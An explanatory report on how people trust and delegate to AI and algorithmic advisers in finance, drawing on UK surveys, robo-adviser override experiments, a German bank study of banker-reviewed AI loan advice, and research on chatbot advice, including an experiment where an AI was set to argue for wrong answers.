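The uncritical users fear a loss of control less, are more than twice as willing to give it up, and are more than twice as likely to believe in a complaints route that doesn't exist. They make up over half of the people who would use autonomous AI (51% of 21% is nearly 11 percentage points, out of a total of 20). If these services launched tomorrow, many of the first customers would misunderstand what happens when one goes wrong.

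Regular AI users are less fearful than people who seldom or never use it, even when they distrust what AI tells them. The figures for these critical users are close to those for the general public, but the public figures include both groups of regular users. Subtracting those groups leaves people who mostly use AI seldom or never. Among them, roughly 68% are highly concerned about losing control, and only about 5% would use AI that acts alone.

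Yonder takes this to mean that experience reduces concern. That may be true, and one focus group participant expected to let AI do more once it became familiar. But the same pattern would appear if people who were never very worried had adopted AI first. Age probably plays a part too, because 30% of people aged 25 to 34 would use autonomous AI, compared with 7% of those over 75, and young people also use AI more in general. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same people as they start using AI, or give AI to a randomly chosen group. Until they do, it is risky to forecast that today's sceptics will change their minds.

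A trusting attitude also doesn't prove that a person relies on AI too much. Among people who had used AI while shopping for investments, 78% said they compared its advice with other sources and 18% said they followed its suggestion. For credit cards, the figures were 62% and 25%. These figures are self-reported and come from a sample of only 630 across all products, but they suggest that most users don't simply do what a chatbot tells them. Mills sorts consumers into four types and labels 7% of them "over reliant" because they have low confidence in using AI and trust its honesty, not because of how they use its advice.

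### What the Mills Review concluded

Mills concludes that people will not hand their finances to AI agents until trust, control and access are right, and that a lack of confidence and perceived risk hold back adoption more than the technology does. Among people who have used AI, 75% trust it to explain things clearly, but only 23% trust it to avoid giving misleading information. When Yonder asked what would make people more likely to use AI for their money, the most common answer was clear rules to protect them if something went wrong (32%), just ahead of a proven record of accuracy (30%).

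Avoiding AI can also cost people money. British savers hold around £300 billion in low-interest accounts, and only 9% of adults take traditional financial advice. If an AI agent moved all those savings to accounts paying one percentage point more, savers would earn an extra £3 billion a year. But debt advisers and consumer groups told the review about people who had made poor decisions after chatbots gave them wrong information. The review doesn't estimate how common such cases are, so it doesn't show whether the 59% worry too much or uncritical users worry too little.

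Mills expects customers to move from doing each task towards approving actions, and in some cases towards only observing them. An agent would then need a mandate that the customer gives and can withdraw, with limits that a bank can verify.

Liability is the least settled of these questions. If an agent causes a loss, the blame might lie with the customer who set its limits, the company that built it, the platform it runs on or the bank that carried out the order. Mills predicts that a firm unsure who would be liable will make the customer confirm every step, whatever authority the agent already has. Approval prompts could therefore multiply to protect the bank from claims, even where they do little to catch mistakes.

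Delegation might also weaken people's existing protections. Which?, the UK consumer organisation, told the review that an AI intermediary could break the chain between borrower, lender and seller on which some rights under the Consumer Credit Act depend. A shopper who paid through an agent might then lose a familiar right.

The review recommends that the FCA examine, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose chatbots for financial decisions and what harm results. It also recommends standards for agents that cover identity, authority and liability. COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in October 2026 that the regulator's answer was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clearer". In the same speech she said that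 four in five less experienced investors under 40 had used AI to help with investing. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA has since told AI providers it expects clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial advice, backed by operational safeguards. A good disclaimer might show the 41% who wrongly believe they are protected that they are not, but it would not enable them to recover their money through the ombudsman.

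## Investors who can overrule a trading algorithm

UK adults in Yonder's survey lost the most interest in an AI service when it no longer needed their final approval, but the services were hypothetical and no money was at stake. Several research groups have offered people working algorithms and small real payments, and recorded who accepted the algorithm, who overruled it and how much money that cost them.

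Most of these experiments imitate robo-advisers, which are programs that choose and manage investments with little human involvement. According to *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026), the program usually asks about a customer's goals, finances and attitude to risk, assigns the customer to a category, and suggests or buys the mix of assets meant for that category. It later rebalances the investments. If rising share prices turn a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds into 70% and 30%, the program sells shares and buys bonds to restore the original mix. Fees are usually below 1%, so people with modest savings can afford the service.

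### Three weeks of trading in Pisa

For *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) ran an online stock market for students at the University of Pisa, 409 of whom completed the experiment. Three invented stocks changed price every eight hours for three weeks. Participants could hold one share of each, and in every round they decided whether to buy, sell or keep. They traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, in an order that varied between groups, and then chose one of the two arrangements for the third week. Their pay depended on the value of their portfolio at the end of a randomly chosen week and averaged €17.80.

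Each stock had a hidden state, either good or bad. Its price rose 70% of the time in the good state and 30% in the bad one, and the state stayed the same from one round to the next 80% of the time. A stock that had just risen was therefore likely to rise again, so the best strategy was roughly to keep stocks that had risen and sell those that had fallen. Many investors instead sell winners too early and hold on to losers, a habit economists call the disposition effect.

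The algorithm took over every second round. An active version bought or kept the stocks that were probably in the good state and sold the others, while a passive version prevented trading. About half of the participants with each version could overrule its decisions.

Even the active algorithm made the right call only 54.8% of the time. A stock in the good state rises with probability 70%, and the algorithm keeps it. The chance that it then rises again is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. With probability 30% the stock falls and the algorithm sells it, which is right only if it falls again, and the chance of that is 38%. The total is 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 38% = 54.8%, and the bad state gives the same result. Doing nothing is right half the time. The algorithm made about 30 decisions in a week, so on average it would get 16.4 right, compared with 15 for doing nothing. If the decisions are independent,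 it will be right less than half the time in about one week out of four. Participants could therefore learn very little from a week's trial about whether the algorithm was any good.

### Who kept the algorithm

Only 37% of participants chose to use the algorithm in the third week, although about two-thirds had earned more in their week with it than in their week alone. The active version was more popular than the passive one. Gaudeul and Giannetti had expected the opposite, because the passive version takes fewer decisions away from the investor. Among participants who could not overrule the algorithm, 27% chose the passive version and 40% the active one. Among those who could, the figures were 37% and 43%.

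Overall, take-up was about 7 points higher when participants had the option to overrule the algorithm. In the first version of the paper, *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2021), that difference was not statistically significant. The 2023 version splits the participants by order and reports a highly significant effect of 11 points among those who had used the algorithm most recently. But that group had only 212 people, and a simple comparison of the two proportions suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. The override probably increased take-up a little, but this experiment can't establish that.

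When asked for one reason, 40% of those who turned the algorithm down said they liked to keep control, 25% said they thought it reduced their performance, and 18% said they enjoyed trading. Of those who accepted it, 48% expected better results, and 31% wanted to free their time or their mind.

Participants with the worst trading habits were the least likely to adopt the algorithm. In the quarter with the strongest disposition effect, 32% adopted it, compared with 41% in the quarter with the weakest. The 2021 paper calls the first group the worst performers, referring to how they traded rather than how their trades turned out. When Gaudeul and Giannetti sorted participants by how often their own decisions had proved right, the least successful quarter adopted the algorithm most often (46%, compared with 31% of the most successful quarter). Success over one week was mostly luck, so participants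 were drawing conclusions from noise. Those with a bad strategy and a lucky week needed the algorithm most, but their results gave them little reason to adopt it.

### What overruling cost

Gaudeul and Giannetti measured the quality of trading separately from luck by scoring each decision on whether it was the best one given what an investor could have known. A score of 1 means always making the best trade, −1 means always making the opposite one, and never trading gives 0. In the first week, people who traded alone scored 0.02, so on average they did about as well as if they had never traded.

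The table compares that score with the scores of people who had an algorithm in the first week. The last column multiplies the gain by the share of people who later chose that algorithm, to roughly estimate the value of offering it to everyone.

| Algorithm | Score | Gain over trading alone | Chose it for week three | Gain × take-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, no override | 0.13 | 0.11 | 27% | 0.03 |
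| Passive, with override | 0.17 | 0.15 | 37% | 0.05 |
| Active, no override | 0.55 | 0.54 | 40% | 0.21 |
| Active, with override | 0.32 | 0.30 | 43% | 0.13 |

People who could overrule the active algorithm did so in 22% of its decisions and lost over two-fifths of its benefit. Participants overruled the passive algorithm, which did nothing, only 12% of the time. An expert would have left the active algorithm alone and often overruled the passive one. Like the bookkeeper with 10,000 payments to approve, these participants had an illusion of control.

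An override can therefore persuade people to accept a good algorithm, but using the override can make the algorithm less useful. For the active version, the loss was larger than the gain. Take-up would have had to reach about 70%, instead of 43%, to make up for the loss. This estimate is rough because the scores come from people who had no choice about using the algorithm that week, and volunteers might overrule it less. However, the 2021 paper found that the override was also associated with a stronger disposition effect in the third week, when people had chosen whether to use the algorithm.

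### Why a little control appeals to people

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports a much larger effect on take-up. They asked people to forecast school students' results in a standardised test, and offered them the forecasts of a statistical model that was imperfect but better than most people. Participants chose in advance whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. About a third chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentile points. In a second experiment, allowing adjustments raised take-up from a little under half to around 70%, and take-up was similar whether the limit was 10 points or two.

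An override that more than doubles take-up in this way is worth offering even if people keep only a little under half of the algorithm's benefit. Participants in Pisa kept 56%, so their override would have been worth offering with the take-up that Dietvorst and colleagues found. The limit on adjustments also matters, because someone who can move a forecast by only two points cannot make it much worse, whereas an investor in Pisa could reverse a trade entirely.

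Control may also make an investment feel safer. *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 finding by Rühr and colleagues that people saw less risk in a robo-adviser when it gave the user more control, and expected better performance when it was more automated. Both expectations can be reasonable; a customer who can step in, for example, might prevent a disaster. But in Pisa, the more controllable version of the active algorithm led to worse trading, so perceived risk could easily have fallen along with the quality of the decisions.

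Ellen Langer published her experiments on the illusion of control in 1975. In one, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets, which some chose and others were handed. When asked later what they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen it wanted $8.67 on average and those who had been handed it wanted $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. In another experiment, people who had chosen their ticket were more reluctant to exchange it for one in a lottery with better odds.

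A high asking price for a lottery ticket doesn't prove that the seller thinks it is more likely to win. People may grow attached to a ticket they have picked, or expect to feel foolish if they sell it and it wins. Later research also complicates the idea that people generally overestimate their control. In 2011, Gino, Sharek and Moore found that people overestimated their control when they had little but underestimated it when they had a lot. On this account, people are bad at judging how much control they have, and games of chance such as lotteries can reveal only overestimates because players have no control to underestimate.

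An investment experiment by Charness and Gneezy, published in 2010, casts doubt on how much people value the feeling of control. Participants invested money in a gamble decided by the roll of a die. Most preferred to roll it themselves, but very few would pay to do so, and rolling it did not lead them to invest more. Keeping control cost the traders in Pisa money through worse trades, but they never saw how much. Gaudeul and Giannetti suggest that future experiments could charge for each override, which would show how many people still want control once they know what it costs.

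### A default that investors can change

The University of Essex published a longer experiment in 2026, in which investors with an algorithm could always overrule it. Lambrecht and colleagues had recruited 742 people in the UK to manage an imaginary £50 for ten weeks in 2022, and paid 100 of them, chosen at random, the final value of their portfolio. One group invested alone. A second received a weekly recommendation, based on an earlier test of their attitude to risk, but had to make the investment themselves. For the third group, the robo-adviser made the recommended investment automatically unless they changed it.

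The researchers calculated how far each person's choices fell short of the ideal portfolio for their attitude to risk. They expressed the shortfall as a guaranteed sum of money. If an investor values the ideal portfolio the same as £60 in cash and the chosen one the same as £52, the shortfall is £8.

| | Alone | Advice only | Automatic, but changeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
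| Weeks in which the portfolio moved in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Investors holding only the cash-like asset in the final week | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |

Anyone who always followed the robo-adviser had a shortfall of zero, so £2.55 is the average cost of overruling it, about 5% of the original £50. Investors who could overrule it still kept three-quarters of the £10 benefit. The advice-only group received the same recommendations but lost more than twice as much, partly because adjusting a portfolio takes some effort every week and each adjustment seems to make little difference. With an automatic default, an investor who did nothing still ended up with a good portfolio.

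Some of the overruling came from investors choosing an asset that was always worse than a mixture of the others. The asset, available from the seventh week, returned 120% of the money invested in two of three equally likely cases and 36% in the third. A mixture of the other three assets returned 123% in the first two cases and 42% in the third. The inferior asset still looked like the best single choice, and one investor emailed the researchers to say they would overrule the "bot" to buy it. People who invested alone put 14% of their money into this asset, while those with either kind of robo-adviser put in about 5% or a little more.

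The sums would not apply in a real market, because the experiment's cash-like asset lost 10% a week and its robo-adviser was designed to make ideal choices. Every group could overrule the robo-adviser, so the experiment cannot show whether this option made anyone more willing to accept it. About 80% of the people invited signed up for the ten weeks, whether or not the researchers had promised them a robo-adviser.

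### Whether people object to algorithms or to delegating

In a German experiment, Filiz and colleagues gave 160 students four investment tasks each and let them hand any task to a robo-adviser that always chose the portfolio with the highest expected payment. The students knew this, but delegated only 40% of the decisions. Students who delegated everything could expect to earn €8.13, while those who delegated nothing could expect €6.36, or 22% less. Deciding on another student's behalf led students to work more carefully, but not to delegate more.

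Filiz and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The students certainly relied on the algorithm too little, but neither they nor the traders in Pisa could choose a human adviser instead, and many might have refused one as well. Researchers have to offer both kinds of adviser to find out whether people object to the algorithm or to handing over the decision.

In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2019) had 550 members of the Swedish public make 25 investment decisions. Participants could then replace their decisions with those of an algorithm or a finance professional, depending on their group. Most people in every group kept their own decisions, but 38% gave them up to the algorithm, compared with 26% for a professional who would earn the same as the client and 17% for one on a flat fee.

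In a survey at the end of the experiment, participants reported delegating more to professionals than to algorithms, so the experiment does not show that the Swedish public prefers robo-advisers in everyday life. Few of them may ever have had an offer from a robo-adviser. The experimental algorithm also came from university researchers, who promised that it would maximise expected profit at the level of risk the client chose, a promise no bank can make so simply. In the experiment, trust in the particular kind of adviser best predicted who would delegate.

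In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) tested the effect of the adviser's identity separately from the effect of leaving users the final say. Participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm, each offering a high or low return, with or without the final say. The abstract gives a total of 841 people, though the samples for the three experiments add up to 631. In the first experiment, about an imaginary investment, people had no significant preference for the human or the algorithm. The difference between a 3% and a 21% return explained 20% to 26% of the variation in their choices, while having the final say explained only 1% to 2%. In the second experiment, with £1 of real money, having the final say had no significant effect.

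Control mattered far more in the third experiment, in which the adviser picked a romantic date. It explained 13% to 15% of the variation, more than the accuracy of the match did, and people slightly preferred the human adviser. Schaap and colleagues conclude that people weigh control against benefits and that the balance depends on the kind of decision.

Their investment results seem to contradict those from Pisa, where 40% of refusers wanted to keep control, but almost anybody would give up the final say over £1 for seven times the return. The Pisa algorithm's advantage was small and hard to see, so a preference for control could decide whether people used it. Real robo-advisers are more like the Pisa algorithm, because a customer can seldom tell after a year whether a good return came from the program or the market. A provider that can't demonstrate a clear advantage may have to win acceptance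 by offering an override or, as some banks have tried, having a banker review the advice.

### When the algorithm might be wrong

Most of these experiments understate the value of an override because the algorithm never malfunctioned. In the Pisa and Essex experiments, investors who overruled the best algorithm could only do worse on average. Real software can buy the wrong fund or act on an outdated record of what the customer wants, and being able to intervene may then save the customer a lot of money.

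Suppose a fault in the algorithm would wipe out the whole £50, and the investor would certainly notice and stop it. Based on the Essex figures, an override costs £2.55 in unnecessary changes, so it would pay for itself, on average, if the chance of such a fault over the ten weeks were above about 5%. If the investor would notice only one fault in ten, the chance would have to be above 51%.

A provider could keep the protection and avoid much of the downside by limiting how far customers may change individual trades and giving them a button that stops all trading. Dietvorst and colleagues found that even a small allowance for changes satisfies people. Customers would probably also press the button after bad luck, though. In Essex, investors with the automatic robo-adviser strayed further from its choices after a week in which every risky asset had lost money by chance, not because of a fault.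 It would help to show customers, next to the button, whether the program has broken any limits they set, such as a maximum share of risky assets, because a breach, unlike most bad weeks, is evidence of a fault.

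## Bank customers who trusted AI advice more when a banker had reviewed it

A bank can make customers more willing to accept an algorithm's advice, without letting them override it, by having a banker check the advice and telling customers that a banker was involved. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tried this in 2021 at one of Germany's largest savings banks. Customers followed the advice more often when they knew a banker was involved, although the bankers had not measurably improved it.

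The bank was considering a product that would let customers invest in personal loans. For the experiment, the researchers took real loans from a website where private investors lend to borrowers. The loans were old enough for the researchers to know who had repaid.

### What the bankers added

The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans to predict default. Its inputs were the loan's size, length, interest rate and monthly instalment, and the borrower's income, job and reason for borrowing. It was right for 73% of the loans it had not seen before. It placed each loan on a seven-step risk scale and recommended investing whenever that had a higher expected payoff than keeping the money.

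Twenty-seven experienced bankers from two branches each assessed ten loans in September 2021. They first judged each loan without the AI, then saw its risk level and could change their minds. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers could not copy it. To reward accuracy, the researchers picked two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid €10 for each correct one. The bookkeeper who approves 480 payments a day sees the AI's recommendation without first judging the payment independently, and gets no bonus for being correct.

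The bankers used the AI. Their recommendations matched the AI's about 58% of the time before they saw its risk level and 70% afterwards. But their final recommendations were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). With so few bankers, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points worse to 2 points better. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but the review may have made the recommendations less accurate.

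The bankers had little chance to improve on the AI because they saw the same seven facts. They could not phone the borrower or look at a bank statement.

The researchers chose ten of the loans for the customers and used the bankers' most common verdict on each. These verdicts differed from the AI's recommendations on two loans. The bankers rejected a €5,000 loan to a care worker and favoured a €30,000 loan to an engineer. Both borrowers repaid, so the bankers were wrong about the first loan and right about the second. The AI and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten loans. Investing in every loan would also have been right seven times, since seven of the borrowers repaid.

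### How customers responded

That autumn, research assistants recruited 137 customers who were visiting the two branches. For each loan, customers decided whether to invest an imaginary €100, first without advice and then with it. At least one customer in ten would win the proceeds of one randomly chosen decision in real money. The researchers dropped seven people who had given the same answer throughout, which left 130.

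One group of customers learned that their advice came from an AI. Another group learned that theirs came from a banker who had worked with an AI and had the final say. The fairest comparison uses the four loans on which both groups received the same recommendations and risk levels.

| Decisions that matched the advice on these four loans | AI | Banker working with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before customers saw the advice | 68.9% | 65.5% |
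| After customers saw the advice | 68.3% | 79.2% |

On these four loans, advice attributed only to an AI did not increase customers' overall agreement with its recommendations. Attributing the same advice to both a banker and an AI raised agreement by almost 14 points. All of the advice was correct, so customers who thought it came only from an AI got nearly a third of these decisions wrong by not following it. Mentioning a banker reduced this underreliance.

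Yang and colleagues also analysed all ten loans, allowing for differences in the advice, customers' first decisions, their age and other factors. They estimate that the banker's involvement made customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The estimate was 21.3 points for loans the adviser rated as high risk or worse. For safer loans it was 9.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Customers may rely on a banker more when an investment looks risky, but the difference between those two estimates could be due to chance.

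A third group received the same advice, which bankers had given with the AI's help, but believed it came from a banker alone. These customers followed it about as often as the group who knew that both were involved. If customers had valued the combination of human and machine, the third group should have followed the advice less often.

### Whether the banker or the wording persuaded them

Customers in both groups that knew about the AI read that it had identified 70% of the borrowers who defaulted in a test, but nobody saw a comparable figure for the bankers. This difference could have affected the comparison with the banker-only group. It is less of a problem for the main result, because both groups in that comparison saw the 70% figure.

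The description of the banker also included a promise that the banker's commission was designed so that customers received only advice in their financial interest. It added that the banker could use the AI to give a more accurate assessment. The AI-only description had no promise about pay. Some customers may have been responding to the promise about pay, which a real bank might not be able to make.

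Research on financial advice suggests that such a promise could matter a lot. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment by Kormylo and colleagues in which people rejected advice from human experts who might betray them, and earned 20% less as a result. They did not reject advice from algorithms in the same way. A banker whose pay depends on selling a product might therefore reassure customers much less than the bankers in the German experiment did.

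In 2024, the researchers ran an online experiment that removed most of these differences. They recruited 100 German speakers and analysed the answers of 87. Everyone received the same advice on the same ten loans and read that it was right about 70% of the time. After similar adjustments, participants were 7.1 points more likely to follow the advice if it came from a banker using an AI. That is less than half the estimate from the bank, though the two results are statistically compatible because the samples are so small. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to the effect of a banker's involvement when the bank makes no special promises.

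Participants had also guessed, on average, that an AI would be 69% accurate, a banker 65% and a banker using an AI 76%. These guesses did not predict who followed the advice, and customers at the bank had readily followed a banker who used no AI.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker works mainly through emotional trust, which they measured by asking how comfortable and content people felt about relying on their adviser. Among participants who had been unsure of their first decisions, those with a banker reported more of this trust, and people who reported more of it followed the advice more often. But when the researchers accounted for emotional trust, the banker's effect fell only from 7.1 points to 5.9, so most of it remained unexplained. They also asked about trust after participants had made their decisions, and following the advice may itself have led people to say they felt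 comfortable with the adviser. Emotional trust may be part of the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the main part.

### What following the advice was worth

In the study, customers' payoffs were 44.92% higher when a banker was involved than when they had only the AI. This does not mean that a customer who would have made €100 with the AI alone made €145 with a banker.

The researchers added one to each payoff and compared the logarithms. On that scale, keeping €100 scores about 4.6 and losing it all scores zero, so defaults weigh heavily. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.371. Avoiding eight more defaults in every 100 decisions could account for all of it, since 8% of 4.6 is about 0.37. Avoiding those defaults would be worth about €8 a loan, or roughly 7% of the average payoff.

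A separate calculation for the four loans with identical advice gives a similar answer. Two borrowers repaid with interest of €23 and €17 on each €100 invested, and two defaulted, which in this experiment meant investors lost everything. On average, the right decision was worth €60 more than the wrong one. If the 10.9-point gap between the groups was spread evenly over the four loans, it was worth about €6.50 a loan.

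This gain is relative to other customers who had advice from an AI, so it does not prove that customers were better off than with no advice. Across all three groups, the average payoff fell from €115.15 before the advice to €110.82 after it. One reason is that the AI and the bankers both rejected a five-year loan to a self-employed borrower at 18.25% interest. The borrower repaid, and €100 invested in that loan would have become €231. Payoffs also varied less after the advice, so cautious customers may have thought the lower average worth accepting. There were only ten loans, so one borrower's default could have changed these results.

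### The same reassurance with bad advice

Suppose adding a banker's name to the advice makes customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow it, and that the increase is the same for good and bad advice. Over 1,000 decisions, customers would follow the advice 155 more times, which would correct a mistake when the advice is right and cause one when it is wrong.

| Share of advice that is right | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes caused | Net change in correct decisions |
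|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 155 | 0 | +155 |
| 70% | 109 | 47 | +62 |
| 50% | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| 30% | 47 | 109 | −62 |

The advice at the savings bank is accurate enough that adding the banker's name leads to 62 more correct decisions. If only 30% of the advice were right, adding the name would lead to 62 more mistakes, and customers would feel just as reassured.

Customers can also lose money by following advice that is usually right. One of the loans paid 10.99% a year for three years, so an investor stood to gain €37 or lose €100. Recommendations to invest in loans like this have to be right at least 73% of the time for customers to break even. At 5.32% interest, the gain is only €17, and the recommendations have to be right 86% of the time. Real investors usually recover part of their money when a borrower defaults, which would lower these thresholds. Still, a bank needs to know more than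 that its advice is right more often than wrong to tell whether persuading customers to follow it will help them.

The calculation assumes that people can't tell good advice from bad, which is too pessimistic if they notice obvious errors. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, offer some evidence on this from South Korea. They asked 400 employees to divide an imaginary pension among 11 products, then showed each person either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, chosen at random. 81% changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation they had seen. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations ended up in people's final choices.

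The recommendations changed how much risk people took but made no detectable difference to their expected return for that risk. People whose first portfolio was less efficient than the recommendation, and so had the most to gain, made larger changes but did not end up significantly closer to it. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference either. People in this experiment had no banker to reassure them, yet the amount of risk they took still depended on which of two AI models had produced their advice.

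### Whether customers would respond the same way today

The main comparison at the savings bank involved only 87 customers, from two branches in similar towns. These customers still visited a branch in 2021 and may have liked dealing with bankers more than customers who do everything on a phone. They were also investing the researchers' money. Someone with €20,000 of their own savings at stake might want a banker's reassurance more, or might examine the advice more carefully and care less about who gave it.

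Both the public and AI have changed since then. In 2021, few customers could have had a long conversation with a chatbot about their money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people considered how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, either alone or in conversation with ChatGPT or another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did with the money. Giving to charity is a very different decision from investing, and the human advisers were other participants with no professional standing. Still, the result suggests that a bank can no longer assume its customers will find a person more appealing than an AI.

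A more accurate AI could also make the banker's review less useful if bankers put in less effort, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did when their AI was more accurate. Yang and colleagues think the banker might also become less persuasive once customers see that the AI is highly accurate. If bankers' effort falls faster than their influence on customers, customers will be reassured by a review that bankers hardly carry out.

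### Reviewers who do improve decisions

Human review can make financial decisions more accurate, but this seems to depend on what the reviewer knows. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) is an interview with Tian Lu about a field experiment in which people reviewed an algorithm's loan decisions. The reviewers and the algorithm did better together than either could alone. The improvement came from a small number of cases where the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed to contradict one another, so the reviewers could tell that it might be wrong. When they could see those factors, they overruled the algorithm about as often as before but were better at choosing which decisions to overrule. Reviewers who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

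A reviewer can also find information that the AI doesn't have. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI uses more than 20,000 variables. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The average profit on a loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI. Officers contributed more when they used information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the applicant's family would help with repayments.

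Even these officers reduced the value of about 43% of the loans. They did worse at the busiest times of day, around public holidays, and when they had personal or career reasons to be lenient. Much of the extra profit came from lending more, as their loans were on average 27% larger than the AI recommended. The gain averaged only 0.2% of the money lent. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms.

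Other lenders might do better without human judgement. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and automated decisions on car loans in a randomised experiment. The automated decisions led to 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates. Human reviewers may also fail to stop the errors that worry the public most. In the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), banking and recruitment professionals in Germany and Italy were just as likely to follow an AI that had not been programmed to be fair as one that had. This casts doubt on laws that rely on human oversight to prevent discrimination.

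A bank has a commercial reason to advertise a banker's review whether or not it improves anything, because reassured customers are more likely to invest. The bank could give customers a better basis for feeling reassured by publishing how often its bankers change the AI's recommendations and how often those changes turn out to be right. In the German experiment, customers would have learned that the bankers changed two of the ten loan recommendations and were right about one of the two.

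## Taking financial advice from a chatbot

The German savings bank could reassure its customers by saying that a banker had worked with its AI. People who ask ChatGPT or Gemini how to invest have no banker involved, so they must judge the advice by how it reads and what they already know. Researchers have measured how safe such advice feels, how readily people follow it and how good it is, but seldom all three in the same study.

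### How safe the advice feels

In July 2026 the FCA polled 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for TV and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. About a third mistakenly expected compensation if the advice went wrong, and Yonder's survey found the same misconception.

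Most of these investors (73%) said AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood the need to check the sources it refers to. Yet 38% thought it fine to base an investment decision solely on what an AI tells them. The last two figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample held both views. Some of them may have meant that they would check the sources before deciding, but others probably know they should check and don't expect to.

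The way an adviser writes also affects how safe the advice seems. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 American adults short stories about financial decisions, such as paying off a credit card or buying travel insurance. Each story came with advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or a member of an online community. The main facts, figures and recommendation were the same across the three styles. Some participants saw a source label that matched the style, some saw a wrong label and some saw none.

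Participants rated the planner's style about a quarter of a standard deviation less likely than the AI's to mislead or cause financial harm. They also thought the online community's style was safer than the AI's, although they considered its source less knowledgeable. When they compared all three styles side by side, 47% ranked the planner's first, 29% the community's and 24% the AI's. The planner's style also came first among people who saw no source. Because a chatbot can write like a planner on request, its advice can feel safer without being any better.

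ChatGPT wrote the AI version and the researchers wrote the other two themselves, so readers may have been responding to the extra care in those two. Participants also worried more about harm when a decision had larger or longer-lasting consequences, which is sensible. They reported only whether they would feel comfortable following the advice, and they had no money at stake.

Chatbots also differ in how human they seem. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask an AI adviser how to invest their savings. Each of the adviser's eight versions had a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot number, and a friendly or machine-like manner. The friendly manner made the adviser seem somewhat more human, the human photo helped a little, and the name made no difference.

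People who found the adviser more human had more faith in its competence, and those with more faith saw less risk in its recommendation. Among people who knew little about finance, each extra point of human-likeness on a seven-point scale was associated with a 0.09-point reduction in perceived risk through this greater faith. Among people who knew a lot, the same indirect reduction was 0.06 points, but human-likeness was also directly associated with a 0.16-point increase, so on balance those who found the adviser more human saw more risk. Reani and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people may take warmth as a sign that the adviser is trying to sell them something.

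These effects are small. The full model accounts for about 7% of the differences in perceived risk. Across the whole sample, people who found the adviser more human saw slightly more risk. The eight designs made no detectable difference to trust. People inclined to trust a chatbot may also be inclined to see it as human, whatever it looks like. A bank therefore can't count on making customers feel safer by giving its chatbot a face.

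### Following an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how often people followed an AI's advice over a series of conversations, not just how they felt about it. None of the questions were about money. They covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, for example whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size.

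Participants answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. It built up a track record in the first four conversations and always disagreed with the participant in the fifth. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

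| Participants who ended up with the AI's answer in the fifth conversation | AI right in the first four | AI wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their own answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their own answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference. The AI led 89% of unsure participants and 44% of confident ones to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

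Reliance fell to a level statistically indistinguishable from chance in only one kind of conversation, where participants were confident and had learned four times in a row that the AI was wrong. Even then, 21% switched to its answer. Random switching would account for less than 3%, and the group had only about 50 people, so this result does not show that they had stopped relying on the AI.

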